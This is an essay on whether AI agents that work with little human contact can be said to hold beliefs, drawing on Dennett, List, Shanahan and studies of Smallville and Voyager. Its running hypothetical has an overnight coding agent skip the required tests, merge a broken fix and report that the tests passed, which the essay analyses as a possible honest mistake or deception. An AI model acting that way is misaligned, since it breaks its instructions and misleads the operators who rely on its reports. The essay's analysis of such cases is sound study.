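# Attributing beliefs to AI agents that act with little social interaction

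## What it means to say that an AI agent believes something

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. When an agent goes wrong, the people in charge of it tend to explain the failure as they would explain a colleague's. They say it thought the file was a copy, or it didn't know the server was live. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes such an explanation true of a person or an animal. Those arguments are now relevant to software that can work for hours while hardly anyone talks to it.

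Suppose a company leaves an AI agent to work alone overnight on a program's code. Its instructions are to fix a bug, run the automatic tests that check whether the program still works, and then merge the fix into the main version. The agent fixes the bug and merges the fix without running the tests. In the morning the operator runs them, and they fail. She tells her manager that the agent believed the tests had passed.

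### Belief, desire and content

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case, without the hint of doubt the word often carries in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that people believe they have heads, or that there is a mug on the desk, without giving either any thought. So the operator can be right that the agent believed the tests had passed even if it never produced those words. For her to be right, the agent must have had a state that could be true or false and that helped to steer what it did.

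The content of the belief is what the agent took to be the case, that the tests had passed. Other attitudes can have the same content. The operator may have hoped that the tests had passed, and her manager may have doubted it. A desire ranks outcomes and, together with the agent's beliefs, moves it to act. If the tests failed, an agent that believes they passed is mistaken, but an agent that wants them to pass is not, and the way to satisfy its desire is to change the code. Philosophers call this difference between belief and desire "direction of fit".

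Neither a belief nor a desire explains an action alone. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep the rain off. Similarly, the operator can't explain why the agent merged without running the tests just by saying that "it believed the tests had passed". She also has to assume that the agent wanted to finish the job and thought another test run would waste time. An agent with the same belief that cared more about certainty than speed would have run the tests anyway. Other pairs of belief and desire would explain the skipped test run equally well. For example, the agent may have expected the tests to fail and cared only about closing the task.

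The operator is also making two claims. She implies that the agent is the sort of thing that has beliefs, and she says that it had this particular belief that night. The general claim depends on how the agent works and how it behaves across many situations, while the particular claim depends on the details of a single run, so settling the first does not settle the second. An agent that has beliefs might skip the tests because it believes that merging starts them automatically, but it might also skip them because the instruction to run them had dropped out of the text it was working from. In that case, it may have had no belief about the tests.

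### A literal claim or a manner of speaking

An operator who says that her AI agent believes something might explain, if asked, that she didn't mean it literally. People also say that the sun goes down and that the thermostat thinks the room is cold. Some philosophers hold that all talk of belief is like this, even when it is about human beings. Instrumentalists regard such talk as a useful tool for prediction. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist, while soft instrumentalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, think beliefs are real in the way that the equator is. There is no line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. Fictionalists instead compare talk of belief to storytelling.

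The usual worry about AI is that saying an agent believes something can be literally true of people but not of machines. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that present systems can support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals and memory, but treats whether anything stronger is justified as a further question for each capacity. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks the step from as-if descriptions to stronger ones is often short. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a situation to be brought about or a ranking of several situations. He finds good reason to ascribe both to many AI systems.

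List argues that the usefulness of explaining an AI system's behaviour in terms of beliefs is evidence that the system has them. A critic may call such explanations just a convenient way of describing a mechanism. But gravity explains physical systems well, which is a reason to think that gravity exists, and List holds that an equally successful explanation in terms of beliefs would be supported in the same way. He adds that a system can be described both as a mechanism and as having beliefs. Similarly, a computer runs applications while electricity flows through its chips, and software engineers could not do without describing it in terms of applications. List treats explanatory success as a sign of agency, much as a driving licence is a sign that its holder can drive. By contrast, Daniel Dennett holds that any system people can predict well by treating it as a rational believer is one.

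The point about levels shows that being a mechanism doesn't rule out having beliefs, but not that any particular mechanism has them. That depends on how much attributing beliefs to it explains that a simpler description doesn't. For the thermostat, it explains nothing more, since "the switch closes below 19 degrees" describes all of its behaviour. The repository agent is a better candidate because the claim that it believed the tests had passed, taken literally, has consequences for its behaviour. One would expect it to list the tests as passed in its summary, go on to steps that make sense only if the program works, and turn back if it came across a failed test. An operator who makes the claim but doesn't expect any of this is speaking loosely. If she does expect it, evidence can count against her claim, and she doesn't have to settle the metaphysical question of whether beliefs are as real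 as mountains or only as real as the equator.

### Language agents and reinforcement-learning agents

The repository agent is a language agent, which is a large language model inside a program that lets it act. A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. The program gives the model a description of the task and of what has happened so far. The model responds with text that includes the next action, such as a command to open a file. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the description, and repeats the cycle. The model by itself does not form lasting memories of its work, so the program also keeps a memory store, the files or notes that hold statements for later steps.

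*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes in detail an early example, the inhabitants of the simulated town Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Everything an inhabitant observes goes into its memory as a sentence. A language model scores the sentences for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise in response to later events. One inhabitant began with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of the town, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into the plan.

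Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a declarative sentence in its memory, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there that begins "You desire that". What matters to them is that the program uses these sentences to choose what to do. The file's label isn't enough, since a programmer could name a file "beliefs" and never let the program open it.

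A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward. At each step it receives an observation, such as the position of the nearest walls in a maze, and picks an action, such as turning left. The result is scored, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers also use reward to train language models, so the two labels overlap, but reinforcement learning doesn't require language, and an agent that has learned to run a maze and has no words is the hardest case for the notion of belief. Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus tied belief to dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on these accounts, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, provided that it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that further its goals.

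### Three senses of little social exchange

Most agents still interact with people often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, measured from when it starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The growth was among the longest turns, where the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

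Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex, OpenAI's agent, working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. These figures are daily totals, not unbroken runs, and OpenAI's staff are unusual users; the median user elsewhere ran Codex only occasionally. Some agents no longer need a person to start them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that stay inactive until an event or a timer starts them, do some work, save a record of it and become inactive again.

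Little social interaction can mean that an agent has no conversation partner during the run. The repository agent has none because everyone has gone home, but that could be different tomorrow. Agents working without people may also still communicate with each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without steering from a researcher. The agents shared notes through a database throughout, and the helpers had instructions to check with a lead agent when a task was unclear.

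Little social interaction can also mean that no community corrects the agent. Nobody objects when it states something false, or holds it to what it stated an hour ago. This correction can be missing even when an agent exchanges messages all day, because its partners may never object. In everyday programming work, users often correct agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts in real coding sessions. An agent working overnight gets no such pushback before morning. A failed test can still show it that something is wrong, but nobody is there to ask the agent to explain itself.

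"Little social interaction" can also mean that the agent has no socially acquired language. The repository agent has one, because its model learned from text that people wrote, largely for one another, and it still uses their words when nobody writes to it. The maze runner has no language, and no partner or corrector either. A philosopher who thinks that belief requires a shared language can therefore object to attributing beliefs to the maze runner, but perhaps not to the repository agent. One who thinks that belief requires continuing correction by others can object in both cases.

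### What depends on the answer

Whether the agent has a belief matters most immediately for predicting what it will do. If it skipped the tests because it believed they had passed, a visible failure should stop it from merging next time. But if it would have merged regardless, an operator who trusts the belief explanation will leave it unsupervised again tonight and find another broken program tomorrow.

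The right repair also depends on the diagnosis. If an earlier run left the line "tests passed" in the notes, the agent had a false belief with an ordinary source, and the remedy is to correct the notes or have the agent check them against the test log. If the agent ranked a quick finish above a working program, accurate notes will not help, and the developers must look at what its training and instructions favour. If the surrounding program cut the instruction to run the tests because the text was too long, the fault is in that program, and explaining the failure by the agent's beliefs would lead developers to look for it in the wrong place.

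List precisely defines the "because" in such explanations. He calls a mental state a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would also have acted that way with it in other, similar circumstances. A researcher can check both conditions in the repository by removing the line from the notes to see whether the agent now runs the tests, then adding a similar line to another project to see whether the agent skips them there.

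Judgments of deception depend even more directly on belief. Suppose the agent's morning summary states that the tests passed. That statement could be truthful, honest, both or neither, under a distinction that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An agent is truthful about some fact Y if its answer never differs from the actual value of Y. It is honest if its answer never differs from its own best guess, which is the value y for which Pr(Y = y | o) is highest in the agent's model of the world, where o is what the agent has observed. In their example, a football referee wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he discounts their correct report that a goal was onside and disallows it. His call is false but honest, because it matches his best guess.

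By the same standard, the false summary is an honest mistake if the agent believed the tests had passed, and dishonest if it believed they had failed. If the agent has no beliefs, it has no best guess to compare with the summary, so the summary is neither an honest mistake nor dishonest.

Blame requires more than belief. Courts treat a planned crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker does, and many people regard free will as a precondition of responsibility. List's three conditions for free will are that an agent acts on its beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. So even a well-supported claim that the agent believed something would not by itself make it responsible for the broken program, and it would not excuse the people who allowed it to merge unattended.

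Whether an agent has conscious experience is a separate question from whether it has beliefs, although consciousness matters on theories such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, which count dispositions to have certain experiences as part of belief.

### The order of the decision

Someone who has to judge a statement like the operator's can take the questions in this order:

1. Decide which system would hold the belief: the language model, the model together with its program and notes, or a whole team of agents.
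2. Decide what standard a belief has to meet. It might be Dennett's standard of successful prediction, or the functionalist one, on which a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes.
3. Ask whether the lack of a partner, of correction or of a shared language rules the system out.
4. Test whether the system meets the standard, by its actions alone if it has no language.
5. Work out which belief it had, from what it did, what it reported and, where there is access, its internal states.
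6. Return to the recorded run, and compare the explanation by belief with explanations that do without one.

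## Deciding which system would hold the belief

When the operator says that "the agent" believed the tests had passed, she could mean the trained model, with the weights (the numbers that determine its output) that the developer set before she used it. She could mean the run that started when she went home, meaning the text the model worked from that night and its calculations on that text. Or she could mean the whole program, including its tools and its memory store. If several copies of the agent were working on the code, she might mean all of them together.

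A system that holds a belief must keep it for a while, change it when the evidence changes, and act differently because of it. The candidate systems differ in how far they meet each condition.

| Candidate | What persists | What new evidence changes | What drives action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The weights, which are the same in every run | Nothing during a run, since only further training changes the weights | Nothing by itself, since it only gives probabilities for the next word |
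| Single run | The text so far, until the run ends or the program cuts it | That text, as each result comes in | The model's response to the text |
| Whole program | The memory store, across many runs | The notes, whenever the program writes to them | Retrieved notes and current observations, by way of the model |
| Group of copies | The common weights and any shared notes | The shared notes, when a copy posts a result | The separate actions of the copies |

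If "all tests passed" appeared only in the output of a command the agent ran, the run could hold the belief that the tests passed, but that belief would not outlast the run. If the agent copied the words into its notes, the program could still act on them a week later.

### Why a bare language model is not enough

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a single call to a language model returns a probability for every word that could come next. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that something that does only this has no beliefs. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". People know that the first answer is about the real world and the second is about a novel, but the model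 does the same thing in both cases. Similarly, "Burundi" may be a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan argues that knowing that the word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe its entries.

Shanahan allows that training may produce complicated mechanisms inside the model, but he argues that the model alone has nothing to check its words against. He holds that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can revise it in light of evidence from the world. One could object that training supplies such a check, especially when developers reward a model for code that runs, which ties the weights to the world more firmly than predicting text would. But this doesn't help the operator, because the weights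 were already fixed that night and the state of her tests could not change them.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he says language models have no beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for them where it would be for a person. He never meant to make a metaphysical claim. A simple chatbot, for example, can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. A system that can take in images, run code or steer an avatar through a game comes closer to the situations in which people ordinarily talk of belief, and Shanahan thinks each step reduces the need for caution. In 2022 he was more reserved, and advised just as much caution about SayCan, a robot with a language model that suggested actions such as finding a sponge, partly because the model had learned language from text alone and not by living among speakers.

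The repository agent can check the code by running the tests and reading the result. But the program runs the command and passes the result back, which is a reason to treat the program, or at least the run, as the believer. How strong a reason this is depends on what the program then does with the result.

### From observation to action in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes how the inhabitants of Smallville turn what happens around them into later behaviour. At each time step, the program sends each inhabitant descriptions of the people and objects within its range of sight. The program labels each stored sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty", with the times it created and last used the record.

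The store soon holds more than the model can take in at once, so the program has to choose which records to include. It scores every record for recency, importance and relevance, scales each score to between 0 and 1, and adds them up. Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record, so a record unused for a day keeps about 89% of its original recency value before scaling. The language model rates the importance of each event from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The program puts the records with the highest totals into the text it gives the model.

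The inhabitant reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The model generates three questions about the latest 100 records. The program retrieves records relevant to those questions, and the model draws conclusions from them, such as that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The program then saves each conclusion in the store with pointers to the records that support it.

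The model also writes a plan for the day in five to eight parts and breaks it down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and the program saves the plan in the store. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. As new observations arrive, the program prompts the model for whether the inhabitant should carry on or react, and turns the answer into movements in the town.

Each inhabitant also has its own map of the places it has seen. The map can go out of date while the inhabitant is away from a place, and the program corrects it when the inhabitant returns. This is a lot like having a false belief and then discovering the mistake. But Park and colleagues say it is only for readability that they describe the inhabitants as acting, and that the inhabitants' behaviour doesn't imply genuine agency. Their experiments measured how believable people found the inhabitants,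 not whether the inhabitants believed anything.

### The stored sentence as the belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory. They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex because it does most of the processing, while the memory files record what the agent takes to be true. They argue that a stored sentence counts as a belief on most theories, because it can be true or false and helps cause what the agent does. They are more doubtful about a language model on its own, because it may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent.

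Park and colleagues' interviews with the inhabitants support part of this. Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she had no access to her stored observations, but described him as enthusiastic about poetry and art when she did. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the stored observations.

But the program may not use a sentence it has stored. When someone asked Tom about the Valentine's Day party, the program retrieved his plan to discuss the election there but not the record that the party would happen, so Tom knew what he would discuss but wasn't sure whether there was a party. People also fail to recall things they believe, so one lapse doesn't refute the proposal. A sentence that the program never retrieves is a worse problem, because it affects the agent no more than a file named "beliefs" that the program never opens.

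Inhabitants also acted on assumptions that nobody had written down. Some walked into the college dormitory's one-person bathroom while it was occupied. They behaved as if it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. The assumption probably came from the model's training.

The words in the file also do not settle what the belief is. A programmer could make the program store the opposite of every observation and reverse it when reading the file. If the refrigerator were empty, the file would contain the sentence "The refrigerator is full", but the inhabitant would still go shopping. On the best version of the proposal, then, the sentence counts as a belief only together with the way the program uses it, so the believer is the whole program.

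### An agent alone in Minecraft

Smallville's inhabitants spend much of their day talking, and much of what they store is what others told them. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft without human help. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, writes code to carry it out, and revises the code using feedback from the game, such as a message that the agent can't make a stick because it needs two more planks. In a separate query, GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the program saves the code in a library of skills. After four unsuccessful rounds, the program lists the task as failed and moves on.

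Voyager observes, stores, retrieves and plans without talking to anyone. But most of what it stores can't be true or false. Code for making a stone shovel either works or doesn't, so it is closer to know-how than to belief. Other agents can use it too. AutoGPT, another language agent, failed every attempt at four new tasks, but with Voyager's library it made a compass in two of three attempts, and a diamond pickaxe and a golden sword in one of three each.

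The better candidates for beliefs are Voyager's lists of completed tasks, failed tasks and chests it has seen. It marks a chest's contents as "Unknown" until it opens the chest. These records can be false. For example, the query that judges success sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. If that happened in all four rounds, the program would list a completed task as failed, and the model would choose later tasks accordingly. Voyager can make this mistake and act on it without anyone having told it anything. By contrast, the program reads the agent's health, position and inventory from the game in every round, so it has little need to remember them.

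Other mistakes came from the model. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow, and it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which the game doesn't contain. The game can reject such an attempt, but that doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake in the next task. The memory-sentence proposal therefore still applies to a solitary agent, but it covers only part of what the agent seems to take for granted.

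### Whether the program is an agent at all

A more basic doubt is whether such programs are agents. The philosopher Patrick Butlin writes in the abstract of *The agency in language agents*, on PhilPeople, that this isn't obvious, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. The program prompts the model for what a character like this would do next, then carries out the answer. That looks more like following a script than pursuing a goal, and a system that pursues no goals has little need for beliefs.

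Butlin's own test is easier for these programs to pass than the objection suggests. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because that kind of learning responds to how much an output helps reach a goal. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on his debate with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he extends this idea by requiring an agent to change itself in response to information about its goals, so that its later outputs serve those goals better over several steps. A basic chatbot is a borderline case on this test. The inhabitants of Smallville pass because of their memory, reflection and explicit goals, and Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts, passes more clearly.

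In these cases the agent learns through changes to the store, not the weights, so the program passes the test rather than the model. The threshold that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* points to the same conclusion. It requires that a system's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals, and that its actions and goals influence all three in turn. Butlin still doubts that the goals of Smallville's inhabitants are desires, partly because the designers fixed those goals and reflection revises only memories.

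Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that a marionette has beliefs, even if it moves exactly as a believer would, because the explanation of each movement depends on what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. They exclude the characters in a novel for the same reason. This reasoning could also exclude John Lin, since the model does something close to what a novelist does when the program prompts it to decide whether John should react to seeing his son out for a walk. The reply in the slides, that no designer has beliefs about the specific outputs, is true but doesn't answer a worry about the model. Shanahan's argument supplies a better reply. If the bare model has no beliefs, it has none about John and can't be his puppeteer. Someone who thinks the model does have beliefs about John can't use this reply, but already accepts that the model is a believer.

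The marionette condition also counts against attributing beliefs to groups. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions, so the company has no beliefs of its own. A team of copies would fail the condition for the same reason if each copy acted on its own beliefs about what the team was doing.

### Characters, and who plays them

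The belief may belong to a character. A language model that continues a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant is writing the assistant's lines, much as it could write Hamlet's. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes prediction as a kind of agent simulation, in which the model infers what a text's author is trying to communicate and continues the text to fit. In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. People could then say fairly freely that a chatbot "believes" something, because the word would describe the character it plays.

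An actor playing Hamlet knows that the sword is blunt, whatever Hamlet believes. If the trained model were like a human actor, it would have its own view of the facts behind every character it played. That is hard to reconcile with Smallville, where one model, a version of ChatGPT, played all 25 inhabitants. After two days in the game, eight of them knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor and 17 did not. The model can't be both aware and unaware of Sam's candidacy. The inhabitants differed in their stored memories, so on such matters the program, rather than the model alone, plays the character. The model does add material of its own. For example, Yuriko described a neighbour called Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

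In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider whether characters might themselves be minds. They take three views most seriously. On the first, the mind is a "virtual instance", roughly a single run of a single model, held together by attention, the mechanism by which a model uses its processing of earlier words to produce later ones. On the second, the mind is the stretch of a run in which the model keeps to one character. On the third, it is all such stretches across every run of that model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports that they regard the evidence as preliminary, and adds that a change of model ends a virtual instance even if the user sees one continuous conversation.

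Suppose the company's program switched to a newer model at midnight. All three views imply that a different mind took over the work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal allows the belief that the tests had passed to continue, because the sentence was still in the notes. The notes are the better guide for explaining a merge at one in the morning, since the new model would learn from them what happened earlier.

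Role play also explains less when the character's actions have real effects. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't kill anyone, but the repository agent's merge broke a working program. To call the agent's belief a pretence, the operator would need evidence of some other state that conflicted with the role and also affected what the agent did. She would have some evidence if the agent reported that the tests had passed but kept a backup in case they had failed.

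### Changing one stored sentence

The operator can also use List's notion of a difference-making cause to find out where the belief lies. She makes two copies of the program, its notes and the repository as they stood just before the merge. In one copy she changes "tests passed" to "tests failed" and leaves everything else alone. Because a model's responses vary, she then starts each copy perhaps twenty times and counts how often the agent runs the tests before merging.

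If the agent runs the tests when the note reads "failed" and skips them when it reads "passed", its behavior depends on the note. The relevant state is then in the memory store, and the whole program is the best candidate for the believer. Putting a different model into the program would test this further. If the same notes lead to the same behavior, the belief doesn't depend on one model's weights.

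If the change makes no difference, she should look at the text the model received, because the program may never have retrieved the note. If the program did retrieve it, an earlier plan or summary may still assume that the tests passed. In Smallville, these assumptions are easy to trace because each reflection points to the records behind it. The text of the current run may also contain the old result. To check, she can clear that text and start again from the notes alone. If the agent then follows the note, the run had been holding the belief.

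An agent that still ignores the note may be relying on the trained model. Wang and colleagues could add to Voyager's notes that cobblestone is not a fuel. If GPT-4 read this and kept writing code that burned cobblestone, the mistaken information would be in the weights, and correcting the notes wouldn't remove it. The repository case is different, because the weights can't contain the results of last night's tests. An agent that merges regardless of the test results in its notes may expect small fixes to be harmless, or it may just favour finishing quickly. Neither explanation would support the operator's claim that it believed these tests had passed.

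When an agent runs as several copies, an investigator can change a note in one copy's private store and then change a note that all the copies share. If changing the private note affects only that copy, the belief belongs to that copy. If changing the shared note affects all of them, the result doesn't yet show that the group believes anything, because each copy may have read the note and formed the same belief.

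An agent can also act on a note that isn't a belief. "Don't run the tests" would change what the agent does, but it is an instruction. To check whether "tests passed" works as a belief, the operator can leave the note in place and put a failed test in the log where the repository agent will find it. If the agent then corrects the note and holds back the merge, the note was working as a belief. If it reads the failure and merges anyway, the note was working more like permission to merge. Users of Smallville could make a similar change to the world. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she noticed, turned it off and made her breakfast again.

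## The intentional stance: belief as what best predicts behaviour

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. It has at most three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is fine. McCarthy knew that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. But he later compared leaving out such simple cases to starting the number system at two on the grounds that nobody needs a number to count one thing.

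McCarthy considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if the words convey the same information about the machine as they would about a person. Saying so is useful if it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. So the operator's claim that her agent believed the tests had passed is legitimate if her manager can learn from it what he would learn from the same words about a human programmer, for instance that a failed test would have held up the merge.

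The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced this approach to belief in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable in this way.

### Three ways to predict a system

People who take what Dennett calls the physical stance predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she works out what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. People who take the design stance ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails, and people can predict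 what the clock will do only from the physical stance.

The intentional stance takes four steps. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. The prediction rarely singles out one action, but it rules out many. A chess player usually has dozens of legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of them are reasonable.

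All three stances apply to the repository agent. The physical stance could in principle predict every command it issues, but nobody could do the calculation. The design stance works well for the program around the model, which returns each command's result and cuts the text when it gets too long. It works badly for the model's choice of command after a failed test, because no developer wrote a rule for that. An operator who takes the intentional stance assumes that the agent wants working code and can read a test log, so she can predict in a few seconds that it will go back to the code.

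### What a system ought to believe

Dennett's rule for the second step is to treat the system as believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special history, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. People apply the rule strictly to one another. Hardly anyone will accept that someone who watched a gun being loaded didn't know it was loaded.

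Under the rule, the operator should assume by default that her agent believed the tests had not run, because it had not run them and whether they had run mattered to its job. If she wants to say that it believed they had passed, she has to explain where the mistake came from. The line "tests passed" in the notes from an earlier run would be enough. Without such a source, she has picked the belief that makes the merge look reasonable, and she could do the same for any merge.

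The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and weakens that assumption as the evidence requires, but the method has no precise rule for how far to weaken it. Dennett accepts that the method gives no stable answer about what people believe when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs.

### Why Dennett calls belief objective

If belief depends on prediction, whether someone has beliefs might seem to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this problem with Dennett by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. The Martians would not need the intentional stance, so from their point of view people would apparently have no beliefs.

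Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every particle correctly and still miss what different movements have in common. They could foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works when they take it is a matter of fact.

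Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with some stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As stray dots are added, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the full list and the pattern is gone.

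His larger example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could exist there, and a self-reproducing version would take about 10 trillion cells. If such a computer were playing chess, someone could predict its next move by tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for its best move. The second method can go wrong, since the program may play badly, but a person can do it in her head.

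For Dennett, belief is therefore objective in the way that the bars are, and people can see it only from the intentional stance because only descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires compress the behaviour that much. He also accepts, though many philosophers dislike the idea, that two observers, Brown and Jones, may have different compact accounts of what Ella believes, with no further fact that settles which describes her real beliefs. Both accounts predict well, but they fail on different occasions. If two such accounts of the repository agent did equally well over the long run, Dennett would say there was nothing more to find out. An investigator shouldn't draw this conclusion from one night's log, since more data breaks most ties.

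### When an attribution counts

Dennett argues that predicting a thing's behaviour successfully can't be enough for it to count as having beliefs. His joking example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

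Philosophers handle such cases in two ways, which William Child distinguished in 1994. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the distinction, pure interpretationism holds that anything people can interpret as having certain beliefs has them. Supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition, usually that beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This condition excludes the lectern, and also the thermometer, which the pure view might have to count as a believer.

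Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the restriction to Dennett, but he is more lenient about thermostats in *True Believers*. He calls the thermostat a degenerate case but still grants it a few belief-like states, because he sees no clear point in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents the world. The stricter reading is better for judging an AI agent because it requires a comparison that can count against attributing beliefs.

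### Scoring a planner against a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a "device" if they specify directly how it responds to its inputs, and as an "agent" if they specify a goal and let it choose good actions for reaching that goal. Each description gives a probability to every move the system makes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence, and Bayes' rule turns the two results into the probability that the system is an agent. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, this is

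P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Suppose the maze runner is crossing an open floor towards the exit. The planner model assumes that the runner wants to reach the exit and knows where it is, and gives each move the runner makes a probability of 0.8. The rival model is the rule "turn right at a wall". The rule doesn't apply on open floor, so this model gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. After ten moves, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.25)¹⁰, or about 110,000 to 1 in favour of the planner. An observer who initially thought the rule a thousand times likelier would now favour the planner by more than 100 to 1.

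In a corridor where turning right at each wall also leads to the exit, both models give each of the maze runner's moves a probability of 0.8. The ratio is then 1, so no number of moves can favour one model over the other. The operator's evidence has the same limitation, because "it believed the tests had passed and wanted to finish" and "it merges whenever it has written a fix" both predict the merge.

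Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices responded only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. Their agents had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
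|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for magenta, then switched to green | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

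The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because it was longer and a simple rule would rarely have ended at the blue balloon. An agent can therefore make many mistakes and still be easier to predict by treating it as an agent.

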